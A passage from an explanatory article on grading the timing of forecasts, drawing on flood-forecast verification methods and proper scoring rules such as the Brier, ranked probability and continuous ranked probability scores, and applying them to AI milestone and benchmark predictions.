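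Squared error combines timing and size errors into a single number, and a small delay can dominate it. If a river rises by 20 m³/s every hour and the forecast has the right shape but is three hours late, the forecast is 60 m³/s too low for most of the rise. After the peak it is too high. Ehret and Zehe tested this on an artificial triangular flood that lasted 17 hours and peaked at 100 m³/s. Shifting the flood by three hours gave a root-mean-square error of 13 m³/s, while increasing the flow by 50% without changing the timing gave 12 m³/s. By this score, a three-hour delay is slightly worse than a 50% overestimate of flow. That weighting follows from the shape of the flood, not from a judgment about which error matters more, and the same delay would score worse on a steeper flood.

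The same thing happens with real floods. Lerat and Anderssen, in *Calibration of hydrological models allowing for timing offsets*, show four floods on the Corang River in New South Wales. In two of them, their model put the peak a day early. The shape was about right but the errors in flow were large, and they warn that adjusting the model to shrink those errors might do more harm than good. They then ran about 110,000 simulations, giving a simple river model rain of the wrong amount at the wrong time and adjusting its storage volume until the flow fitted best. The median storage volume was wrong by a factor of about 1.7 when the fit took only size errors into account, and by about 1.07 when it made generous allowance for timing.

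### The difference in peak times

The simplest measure of timing is the time of the forecast peak minus the time of the observed peak. With several floods, a grader can average these differences with or without their plus and minus signs. *TEEHR Metrics* (2024), RTI International's list of measures for river forecasts, keeps the signs, so the average shows whether forecasts tend to be early or late. Ehret and Zehe describe the version without signs, which shows how far off the forecasts typically are. In the previous section, A's milestones had an average error of one year without signs. With signs, the average is a third of a year late, because A dated one milestone a year too early and another two years too late.

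An error of a day means more in a forecast for tomorrow than in one for next week. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has evaluation software called WRES that offers a second version for this reason. WRES's *Evaluation Declaration Example 4* (2024) divides the timing error by the time from the start of the series to the observed peak:

relative timing error = (forecast peak − observed peak) / (observed peak − start)

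A negative result means the forecast peak was too early. If A made the 2027 forecast in 2024, four years before the capability arrived, the relative error is −1/4. If A made it in 2026, the relative error is −1/2. Adding 1 to the relative error gives the predicted wait divided by the actual wait, the pace multiplier that a later section applies to the AI 2027 scenario.

Dividing the timing error by the actual wait penalizes forecasts that are too late more than forecasts that are too early. Suppose one forecaster says something will take three years and it takes six, and another says six and it takes three. Both were wrong by a factor of two, but their relative errors are −0.5 and +1. The relative error can never fall below −1 when a forecast is too early, but it has no upper limit when a forecast is too late. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the forecast wait to the actual wait would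 treat these forecasters equally.

Peak times are easy to read off a graph but harder to identify automatically. Some floods have several peaks, and the software must select one. It usually pairs each observed peak with the nearest forecast peak, which may belong to a different flood. A peak-time error also reflects only one moment, so a forecast can predict the peak time exactly and still show the river rising half a day too soon.

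### Series Distance

Ehret and Zehe wanted an automatic method that would work the way a hydrologist compares two curves by eye. They called it Series Distance, and it has these steps:

1. Choose a flow that separates floods from ordinary low water. Each stretch above it is an event.
2. Match forecast events with observed ones. By default, two events match if they overlap in time, and each event can have only one partner.
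3. Divide each event into rises and falls. If one curve has more peaks than the other, remove the shallowest dips until the numbers agree.
4. Pair points at the same relative position in matching segments. The point 30% of the way through the observed rise goes with the point 30% of the way through the forecast rise.
5. For every pair, record the difference in time and the difference in flow. Average each of them separately.
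6. Count the events without a partner, and report hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), a measure called the threat score.

Suppose an observed rise starts at hour 10 with a flow of 50 m³/s and peaks at hour 20 with 150. The forecast rise starts at hour 14 with 50 and peaks at hour 22 with 130. Halfway up, the observed flow is 100 at hour 15 and the forecast flow is 90 at hour 18, so the forecast is three hours late and 10 m³/s too low. A squared-error measure would instead compare the two curves at hour 15, when the forecast is 60, so the error would be 40 m³/s.

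After the peak, comparing the forecast and the observed river at the same hour works less well, because one may be falling while the other is still rising. The rain mostly determines the rise, while the fall depends mostly on the soil, slope and shape of the land. Series Distance compares rises only with rises and falls only with falls.

Ehret and Zehe tried the method on eight forecasts of a small flood on the river Iller in Germany. One forecast had the smallest size error of the eight, 5.0 m³/s, and the largest timing error, 15.6 hours. Root-mean-square error ranked it last without showing that most of its error was in timing. They also ranked the forecasts by eye and, for each measure, added up how many places its ranking of each forecast differed from theirs. The total was 20 for root-mean-square error, 26 for peak-time error and 3 for the three parts of Series Distance combined. This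 is weak evidence, since the researchers both did the ranking by eye and chose how to weight the three parts, with half the weight on the threat score. But Seibert, Ehret and Zehe (2016), in *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations*, mention a later comparison with expert judgement in which the method also did better than the standard measures at high flows.

An earlier design converted timing and size errors to a common scale at a fixed rate, for example by treating one hour as equal to 10% of flow. The software could then pair each point with the nearest point on the other curve and report one distance. Ehret and Zehe abandoned this design because, when a forecast flood was much too small, most of its points were paired with the bottom of the observed rise and the top was left unmatched. Combining the errors from the start also hid whether the model was wrong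 about timing or size.

### Six years of floods on an Alpine river

The 2016 version changed step 3. Small wiggles in either curve had often produced absurd pairings, so the new procedure merges minor rises and falls into their neighbours, one at a time, and keeps the result with the lowest total penalty. The penalty can include the amount of merging, the timing error and the size error. In their case study, Seibert and colleagues gave timing five sevenths of the weight and size none, because those weights produced the pairings that looked best to them. This favours pairings with small timing errors, so the timing errors it reports are probably somewhat too low.

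The researchers applied the method to six years of hourly flow from a small river in western Austria, with 123 floods. All 123 had a match, so there were no misses or false alarms. This result was easier to achieve because the model received measured rain rather than forecast rain, and the researchers marked the start and end of every flood by hand. They had tried several automatic ways of finding events, but none worked across different kinds of river.

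The timing errors were large. Leaving out the most extreme quarter or so of the errors, forecasts of the rises were up to about eight hours early or late, when an average rise lasted 37 hours. Forecasts of the falls ranged from about 22 hours late to 16 hours early. Timing and size errors were largely uncorrelated, so knowing that a forecast flood was too big told you little about whether it was late. In a case like this, a score that combines the two errors loses information.

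Measuring timing errors did not automatically improve forecasts. Seibert and colleagues used past errors to draw bands around the simulated flow, wide enough to contain 80% of the observations. Bands based on both timing and size errors were 8.2 m³/s wide on average, compared with 5.1 m³/s for bands based on size errors alone. The size-only bands were sharper overall, but they became extremely narrow on steep rises, leaving almost no allowance for uncertainty about when the river would start to rise.

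### Stretching time until the curves fit

Dynamic time warping pairs points differently. Speech researchers developed it to recognise a word whether someone says it quickly or slowly. *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind Time* (Samara, Laperre and colleagues, 2021) uses it to grade forecasts of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun. The method has three rules. The first points of the two series must pair with each other, as must the last points. The pairing can't go backwards in time. Every point needs at least one partner, but it may have several.

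Among all the pairings that follow these rules, the method finds the one with the smallest total difference in size. If *s* and *q* are the two series, the cost of the best pairing up to point *i* of one and point *j* of the other is

*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*s*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ| + the smallest of *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1), *D*(*i*−1, *j*) and *D*(*i*, *j*−1)

The computer fills in a grid of these penalties from one corner to the other. The last cell is the score, and 0 is perfect.

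Take an invented flood with flows of 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0 over eight hours, and a forecast of 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is the same flood an hour early. Hour by hour, the squared errors add up to 30, exactly the same as for a forecast of no flood. Time warping finds this pairing:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
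| Observed flow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast hour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Forecast flow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in flow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total penalty is 0, while a forecast of no flood gets a penalty of 8, so the forecast that predicted the flood ranks higher, as most people would want. The time differences between the paired hours also show that the forecast flood was an hour early.

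However, the method doesn't penalize stretching time. A forecast of 0, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 0 also scores a perfect 0, because all four of its 5s can pair with the single observed 5. That forecast has nearly three times as much water as the real flood and keeps the river at its peak for four hours instead of one. A forecast with the right shape also scores 0 no matter how early or late it is, provided that both series begin and end at low water. Ehret and Zehe rejected the method for floods because the stretching discards the time of the peak. It would be even less useful for grading yes/no milestones. In the yearly table for 2025 to 2030, A would get a perfect score for naming any year from 2026 to 2029.

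Samara and colleagues list ways to limit the stretching. One is a window that lets each point pair only with points close to it in time. With a one-hour window, the forecast an hour early still scores 0. A forecast two hours early scores 10, which is worse than the 8 for predicting no flood, so the double penalty returns just outside the window. Another way is to multiply the accumulated error by a factor whenever the pairing stretches time. This discourages stretching in most cases, but an exact copy of the flood at the wrong hour has no accumulated error to multiply, so it still scores 0.

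The total cost is therefore not enough to grade a forecast. Samara and colleagues also report the time and size differences between paired points, which is close to what Series Distance does. They also note that the choice of start and end dates strongly affects the result, and recommend starting and ending in quiet periods.

### Wavelets and moving water

A river's flow varies on several timescales at once. Snowmelt may raise it every afternoon, while rainstorms raise it for days. Towler and McCreight (2021), in *A wavelet-based approach to streamflow event identification and modeled timing error evaluation*, measure a separate timing error for each timescale. Their method slides a wavelet, which is a short burst of waves, along the flow record, stretches it to different lengths, and finds where and at what length it fits the flow unusually well. It then compares how far through each wave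 the observed and simulated flows are, and converts the difference into hours.

In a test on a Texas flood that researchers had shifted five hours late, the method recovered the five hours exactly at the dominant timescale of 22 hours. But it can't measure an error longer than half the timescale, so at timescales shorter than ten hours, the late flood appeared early. Similarly, if AI companies released a new model every 12 months, a forecast that was seven months late would look five months early.

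Towler and McCreight calculate timing errors only for events that the model reproduced. On the Taylor River in Colorado, the US National Water Model was six hours early on average for the 8 of 11 daily snowmelt events it caught. It caught none of the slower variations caused by summer rain, so these had no timing error. On a river in New Hampshire, the second version of the model would look worse if judged only by its typical timing error, which grew slightly from 3.9 to 4.2 hours early. But it caught 97% of events at one timescale, up from 82%.

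Hydrologists can also use the Wasserstein distance, a form of the optimal transport described in the previous section. Magyar and Sambridge (2023), in *Hydrological objective functions and ensemble averaging with the Wasserstein distance*, apply it to hydrographs, moving water through time instead of across a map. They also use it to average forecasts. When two forecasts have peaks at different times, their ordinary average has two low peaks that neither forecast contained, while the transport-based average has one full peak in between. As with rain, the distance doesn't measure errors in the total amount of water. Ehret and Zehe also object that it can move water from a rising part of the hydrograph to a falling part.

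### Forecasts that repeat the last observation

A model can score well even if its forecasts are always late. River flow changes little from one hour to the next, so a model that repeats the latest measurement usually has a small error, but its forecast flood starts after the real one.

de Vos (2005) studied this problem in neural networks that predict river flow from rain. Networks that received previous flow as an input had the best overall fit, but their predictions lagged behind the river. A combination of other inputs, including moving averages of rain and flow and an estimate of soil moisture, gave good timing and a worse overall fit. A developer who chose between these networks by overall fit would have picked the one that warned people too late.

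A lag is especially hard to detect from the score when flow rises steadily. The documentation of hydroGOF, a software package for comparing simulated and observed flows, includes a series that rises by 1 at each of ten steps and a simulation that runs one step ahead of it. The squared errors add up to 10, compared with 82.5 for predicting the average every time, so the skill relative to the average is 1 − 10/82.5 = 0.88. Repeating the last observed value would produce a simulation one step behind, with the same score. Its skill relative to the "no change" baseline would be 0, because the two forecasts are identical.

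The same trick works with AI benchmarks. Suppose the best score on a test rises by 2 points a month, and each month a forecaster predicts that the score in a year's time will be the same as today's. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but each one is 24 points too low and 12 months late. On a steady trend, a "no change" forecast is always late by exactly its lead time. So if moving a forecaster's curve earlier by the lead time makes it fit almost perfectly, the forecaster has probably been copying the latest result.

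### Stating a benchmark error in months

On a steadily rising curve, an error in points is also an error in months. Let *f*(*t*) be the forecast score at time *t*, and suppose that real progress follows the same curve but *d* months later. The actual score is then *f*(*t* − *d*), and the gap between the two scores is roughly *d* times the slope of the curve. Rearranged, this gives

timing error ≈ amplitude error / slope

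Suppose a forecast predicted a score of 70 for June 2027, the actual score is 60, and both curves rise by 2 points a month. The forecast was 10 points too high, or five months too early. The forecast curve passed 60 in January, and the actual curve will reach 70 in November. Best scores never fall, so the grader can't mistakenly compare a rise with a fall and can skip most of the work Series Distance does for rivers.

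If the two curves have different slopes, there are two ways to measure the timing error. Suppose the forecast curve rises by 2 points a month and the real one by 1. The forecast curve passed 60 five months ago, but the real score will need ten more months to reach 70. The grader can calculate the five months now, but the ten months depend on future progress. The ten-month figure is what matters to someone told to expect a score of 70 in June. A grader who reports an error in months should say which of the two it is.

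The conversion works badly when the slope is very small or changes quickly, as these invented cases show:

| Curve | Forecast | Actual | Slope used (points a month) | Amplitude error / slope | Real timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70 | 60 | 2 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Nearly flat | 21 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 months | Unknown |
| Saturating | 95 | 90 | 1.16 | 4.3 months | 6 months |
| Sudden jump | 80 | 20 | 5 | 12 months | 4 months |

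On the nearly flat curve, a one-point difference in score corresponds to ten months. If scores vary by a point between two runs of the same test, the ten months may be noise. Hydrologists have the same difficulty at low water. Seibert and colleagues say timing errors are hard or impossible to detect there, and they measure only size errors. Lerat and Anderssen measure timing from the running total of flow. That total stops rising when the river is dry, so they had to add a small artificial slope to get any answer.

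In the saturating case, the share of questions that AI systems get wrong halves every six months, and the forecast was six months too early. It predicted an error rate of 5%, and the actual rate is 10%. Dividing this five-point gap by the current slope of the real curve gives a timing error of 4.3 months, and dividing it by the slope of the forecast curve gives 8.7. Counting halvings gives the correct answer, because the two rates are one halving, or six months, apart. Two years later, the same six-month error would produce a gap of only 0.3 points. Counting halvings stops working if the test itself is faulty. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, scores will level off at around 96% and may never reach a forecast 97%, which would leave no actual date to compare with the forecast.

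In the last case, the forecast had the score jumping from 20 to 80 in March, but the score stayed at 20 until a new model raised it to 80 in July. A grader who checks in May finds an error of 60 points, divides it by the year's average slope of 5 points a month, and concludes that the forecast was off by 12 months. A grader who checks in August finds no error. The actual timing error is four months, which a grader can find by comparing the dates of the two jumps, as hydrologists compare the times of two peaks.

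Real benchmark records contain many small jumps, because the best score changes only when someone releases or tests a better model. Suppose a new model adds 12 points every six months, and a forecaster draws a straight line through the score at each release. The day before the next release, the line is almost 12 points above the record and the forecast looks nearly six months too early, but a day later the error is zero. Comparing the line with the record only on release days avoids this problem.

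## Scoring a probability spread over possible dates

Measuring a timing error requires a forecast date to measure from, and few AI forecasters have only one date in mind. Someone who says "2027" may be nearly certain of that year or may think it only slightly more likely than 2028. These beliefs call for different preparations, and a single year doesn't show which one the forecaster has. A probability distribution does, because it assigns a probability to each possible date and the remainder to "later or never". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that all forecasts should take this form. A good distribution is as narrow as possible while remaining calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

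### What makes a score proper

Some scores reward forecasters for misstating their probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a forecasting website, gives an example. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. A fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, but one who understates the chance as 5% scores 0.80.

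A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something they don't believe. It is strictly proper if every misreport makes the expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term comes from the event's uncertainty, and the forecaster can't change it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

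Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is also proper, so a grader can safely add up scores across many questions. A skill score, which compares a forecaster's score with a baseline's in a ratio, is generally improper. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible when there are many independent forecasts, but with only a handful of AI milestones, it is safer to report the two scores side by side.

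Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities, even when the scoring rule is proper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments did this by paying only the top few places. Metaculus has since changed how it divides its prizes. Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, used a scoring rule that wasn't proper.

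### Asking whether it has happened yet

The yearly scores in the running example were also proper, but they penalized A twice and did not reflect how far off A was. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that the Brier score treats several possible outcomes as interchangeable labels. The order of the years therefore doesn't affect the score. Asking "has the capability arrived by the end of 2027?" instead of "does it arrive in 2027?" makes the order count.

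| Arrived by the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A's forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B's forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C's forecast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

A is wrong only at the end of 2027, when the capability had not arrived as forecast. B is wrong at the end of 2028 and at both later deadlines. A now beats B, and the score rises with the size of the timing error. A forecast two years off scores 2, and one three years off scores 3. The softened version of A's forecast, with 60% on 2027 and 20% each on 2026 and 2028, scores 0.68.

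The total is still proper because each column is a Brier score for a yes/no question. If C thinks the four years are equally likely and reports that, C's expected total is 0.625. Putting all the probability on 2027 instead would raise it to 1.

B's total depends on the last deadline scored. Saying "not by 2030" earns the same score as naming 2031. If the deadlines ran to 2040 and B said no to all of them, B's total would be 13. B can still win if the event happens near the last deadline. If the capability had arrived in 2030, B would have scored 1 and A would have scored 3. That seems fair, since B would have been wrong about only the final year.

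### From ordered categories to exact dates

Epstein introduced this kind of score in 1969 as the ranked probability score, for outcomes in ordered categories, such as temperature bands. In *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*, Tippett (2008) defines it as the sum of the squared differences between cumulative forecast probabilities and cumulative observed ones. A cumulative probability is the chance that the outcome falls in a given category or any earlier one. In the running example, the categories are the six years and "after 2030".

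Epstein's formula, as printed in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013), runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and includes a term that grows with the number of categories between forecast and outcome. It looks quite different but simplifies to 1 − (total in the table ÷ number of deadlines), so A scores 0.83, B 0.50 and C 0.94. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) credits Murphy (also 1969) with the result that the score is strictly proper. With only two categories, it is the ordinary Brier score.

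When a forecast names a single year, the penalty grows in proportion to how many years off it is. Some graders would rather punish large errors more heavily, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes an alternative by Galdran that adds up the absolute differences and squares the sum. This alternative isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2027, 2028 and 2029 are equally likely. Under Galdran's rule, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.81, but claiming to be certain of 2028 lowers it to 0.67. Under the ranked probability score, the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, 0.44 compared with 0.67.

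Yearly deadlines can't distinguish January from December. A grader could use monthly or daily deadlines instead, weighting each by the length of time it covers. With ever shorter intervals, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*t*) − **1**(*t* ≥ *y*)]² d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and *y* is the date it happened. The term **1**(*t* ≥ *y*) is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) describe the integral as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. In a set of slides, Gneiting calls the origins of the CRPS unclear and lists publications from 1976, 1977 and 1985.

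If a forecaster states a single date *x*, then *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at *x*. The squared difference is 1 between *x* and *y* and 0 everywhere else, so the integral is the length of that interval:

CRPS = |*x* − *y*|

When a forecast names a single date, its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the absolute timing error. If forecaster A meant 1 July 2027 and the capability arrived on 1 April 2028, A's CRPS is 0.75 years. A grader can therefore compare people who name one date with people who give a full distribution on one scale, in units of time.

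An equivalent formula shows how the CRPS treats uncertainty:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

*X* and *X*′ are two dates drawn at random from the forecast, and E stands for the average. C's four years are 2, 1, 0 and 1 years away from 2028, an average of one year, which is the same as A's error. Two years drawn at random from C's forecast are 1.25 years apart on average. Subtracting half of that from the one-year average gives C a score of 0.375. Without the subtraction, forecasters would do best to name one date in the middle of their range, however unsure they were. Spreading the probability too widely still worsens the score. A forecaster who gave 10% to each year from 2026 to 2035 would score 1.45, worse than A's score of 1.

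Many people give only a few points of a distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2040. Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, point out that the grader must then fill in the rest of the curve before calculating the CRPS, so part of the score reflects the grader's guess. The quantile score avoids this by grading each stated date separately. Suppose a forecaster gives probability α that the event will happen by date *q*. The penalty is α times the gap in years if the event comes after *q*, and 1 − α times the gap if it comes before. For an event in 2028, the three dates above add penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. The last date is 12 years off, but only a tenth of that gap counts because the forecaster gave a 90% chance that the event would happen by then. The quantile score is proper, and Pic and colleagues show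 that averaging it over all percentiles and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect for a yes/no question or a choice of years. C gave 25% to 2028 and scores −1.39. A and B gave it 0%, so both score minus infinity, and A's one-year error is scored the same as B's denial.

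*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) calls a score "local" if it looks only at the probability given to the actual outcome. A local score gives no credit for putting probability on dates close to the right one. The softened version of A's forecast put 20% on 2028 and the rest on the two years before it. Another forecaster might put 20% on 2028 and 80% on "not by 2030". Both get −1.61 on the log score, which is local. On the ranked probability score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.68 and the second 1.92.

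The football paper argues against the ranked probability score, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also argues for local scores. One reason to prefer local scores is that only one outcome happened, so a forecaster's score shouldn't depend on how they spread the remaining probability over the outcomes that didn't. This reason is more persuasive for football, where a bettor who backed a home win gets nothing from a draw, than for dates, where a near miss is still useful.

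Metaculus nevertheless uses the logarithmic score for date questions, according to its FAQ as of August 2026. Any exact date has a probability of zero, so the site uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true date. It rescales the range of each question so that a flat forecast has a height of 1, and adds 0.01 to every curve to prevent infinite penalties. For a question with fixed limits at both ends, the version of the score that compares forecasters with chance is

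score = 100 × ln(height at the true date) / 2

On a question that covers the ten years from 2025 to 2034, a forecaster who spreads all their probability evenly over 2027 has a curve with a height of about 10 in that year, and scores about +115 if the capability arrives then. The score is −230 whether it arrives in January 2028 or December 2034. A smoother curve centred on 2027 would leave some height in early 2028, so most forecasters get some credit for a near miss, but the amount depends on how they drew the curve.

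Metaculus researchers also used the CRPS to check the site's record on AI. They scored 88 resolved questions with numeric or date answers, rescaling each range to a length of 1. The typical forecast of the site's users scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat distribution. A second combined forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards the extremes, scored 0.103. The logarithmic score showed a wider gap between these two forecasts because it penalizes overconfidence more heavily. One of the researchers said that local scores, such as the logarithmic score, have more appealing theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice.

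### Events that have not happened yet

A grader at the end of 2027 can't know when the capability will arrive, but does know that it missed the first three deadlines. Counting only the deadlines that have passed gives an interim score:

| Graded at the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

B leads at first, and deserves to, having been right about every deadline so far.

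The same cut-off has to apply to events that have already arrived. In 2028, the grader knows that the capability will count as having arrived by the end of 2029, but should still wait to score that deadline. Milestones that haven't arrived can't be scored on it yet, so scoring it early would include only cases where the answer was yes. Forecasters could then improve their scores by overstating the probability of arrival by 2029.

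Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifetimes, has standard methods for unfinished records. If a medical study ends while a patient is alive, the date of death is "censored": the researchers know only that it lies after the end of the study. For an AI milestone that hasn't arrived by date *c*, the censored version of the CRPS stops the integral at *c*:

∫ *F*(*t*)² d*t*, from the date of the forecast to *c*

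The censored logarithmic score is ln(1 − *F*(*c*)), the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening after *c*. Metaculus does something equivalent when an event falls outside a question's range, scoring all the probability beyond that end of the range as a forecast on a yes/no question.

Censoring is harder to handle when tracking stops at different times for different events, for instance because the owner of a benchmark stops running it. Survival analysts then give extra weight to similar events that are still tracked. This works only if when tracking stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. Benchmarks often fail this condition, since an owner may retire one because AI systems have nearly solved it.

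Leaving out the unfinished cases is worse. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2025 to 2034, and exactly ten arrive every year. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. At the end of 2027, 30 milestones have arrived, on average in 2026, while the average forecast date lies between 2029 and 2030. A grader who looks only at those 30 will conclude that the forecaster's dates were three and a half years too late. Scoring all 100 milestones by deadline shows that the forecasts were right, since the forecaster expected 10%, 20% and 30% to have arrived by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and those percentages had. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, call the distortion from counting only finished cases a "surprisingly early bias", because events that came earlier than expected are overrepresented among those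 that have already happened.

Questions that can end early cause a similar problem when forecasters can update. Metaculus averages each person's score over the life of a question. An older copy of the Metaculus FAQ, from 2024, describes Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing a job at a review this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the average covers only the time until the answer is known, the honest forecast earns an expected 36 points. Forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards earns an expected 68, because if Alex is dismissed this week, only the 99% forecast counts.

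To fix this, the site averages scores over the question's whole planned life and enters zeros for the time after an early answer. An honest forecast then earns 56 points, and one that uses the trick earns 48. Metaculus had already announced a change to address early answers in *New scoring system* (2016).

### Why forecasters gain by naming early dates

Even a proper score can reward dishonest forecasts if the outcome affects when forecasters receive it. The question "Will this capability arrive by 2030?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030. Hoga and Lehmann analyze this problem for forecasters who receive their score as soon as the answer is known and value early rewards more than late ones.

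Their first example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. Alice can win the match in game two or game three, but can lose it only in game three. If each game is a coin toss, she has a 75% chance of winning the match, including a 50% chance of winning it in game two. Suppose the forecaster values a point received after game two 20% more than a point received after game three. The best report under the Brier score is then (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 77%. If the question instead asks whether Alice's opponent will win, the best report is below the true probability of 25%.

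Their theorem extends this to a whole distribution of dates. Let *F*(*t*) be the forecaster's honest probability that the event happens by time *t*. Let *T* be the date of the event, or the closing date of the question if the event hasn't happened by then. The forecaster receives the CRPS penalty at *T* and discounts it at rate *r*, so a point received at *T* is worth *e*^(−*rT*) points today. The report with the lowest expected discounted penalty is

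*G*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) × E[*e*^(−*rT*) | *T* ≤ *t*] / E[*e*^(−*rT*)]

The average in the numerator covers only the cases in which the event happens by *t*. Those are the earliest cases, in which a point is worth the most, so the ratio is never below 1 and *G*(*t*) ≥ *F*(*t*) at every date. In words, the forecaster multiplies the honest probability of each date by the present value of a point received on that date, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

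Suppose C values a point received this year 20% more than one received next year. C believes the event has a 25% chance of happening in each year from 2026 to 2029, but gets the highest expected reward by reporting about 32%, 27%, 22% and 19%. If the event happens in 2028, that report has a total squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.375 if C had reported 25% for each year.

If the event is equally likely at any time up to a closing date τ, the formula becomes

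*G*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*rt*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*r*τ))

With a period of ten years and a discount rate of 10% a year, a forecaster does best by reporting a 62% chance of arrival within five years when the honest figure is 50%. An extremely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible date. The theorem holds for any discounting in which a later reward is never worth more than an earlier one. If the event might not happen before the closing date, discounting also raises the reported chance that it will.

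### What the Metaculus data show

To see whether real forecasters behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann collected 2,005 yes/no questions from Metaculus whose answers were known by August 2024 and sorted them by hand. In 775, the answer would come on a scheduled date, as with an election. Another 798 could get only an early yes, 197 could get only an early no, and 235 were ambiguous. The main comparison is between the first two groups, using 215,581 predictions by 202 people who had forecast at least 40 questions in each group.

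Forecasts for scheduled events were close to calibrated. When people said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time if it was scheduled and 17.1% of the time if it could come early. The gap was wider at higher probabilities:

| How often the events happened | Typical forecast, scheduled | Typical forecast, early yes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | about 70% | 79% |

These forecasts come from a straight line fitted to the data, and the line works less well at high probabilities. For events that could come early and happened 90% of the time, it implies an impossible forecast of 100.4%.

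The gap barely changed when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the two groups by topic, compared each forecaster only with themselves, or kept only each person's first or last forecast on a question. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score for events that could come early and 0.0023 for scheduled ones. They estimate that removing the difference would have improved accuracy by at least 3.5%.

The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its cause. People may simply expect too much change, and questions about whether something will happen by a given date are usually about change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias should reverse on questions that can resolve early only as "no". Forecasts did tend to be too low on the 197 questions of that kind, but the pattern was less clear, and most of those questions were about sports and other competitions.

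The size of the effect is also hard to explain by impatience alone. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely does best by reporting 79% only if a point for a yes is worth about 60% more to them than a point for a no. Half of the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, and at a discount rate of 10% a year, a yes that comes four months early would justify a report of only 71%. People often discount short waits more steeply than that, but the difference is large enough that a general tendency to expect change probably contributes. Hoga and Lehmann suspect the opposite, that a pure reward-seeker would have distorted the forecasts much more than these people did.

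Applying the result to AI timelines requires some extrapolation. Only 2% to 3% of the predictions were about AI, and the study didn't include questions that ask for a date. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect over longer periods because discounting accumulates over time. Most of the site's long-term questions had no answer yet.

### Four remedies

One remedy is to increase the reward over time so that the forecaster loses nothing by waiting. The grader would multiply the score by *e*^(*rt*), but that requires knowing each forecaster's discount rate, *r*, and makes the scores hard to follow.

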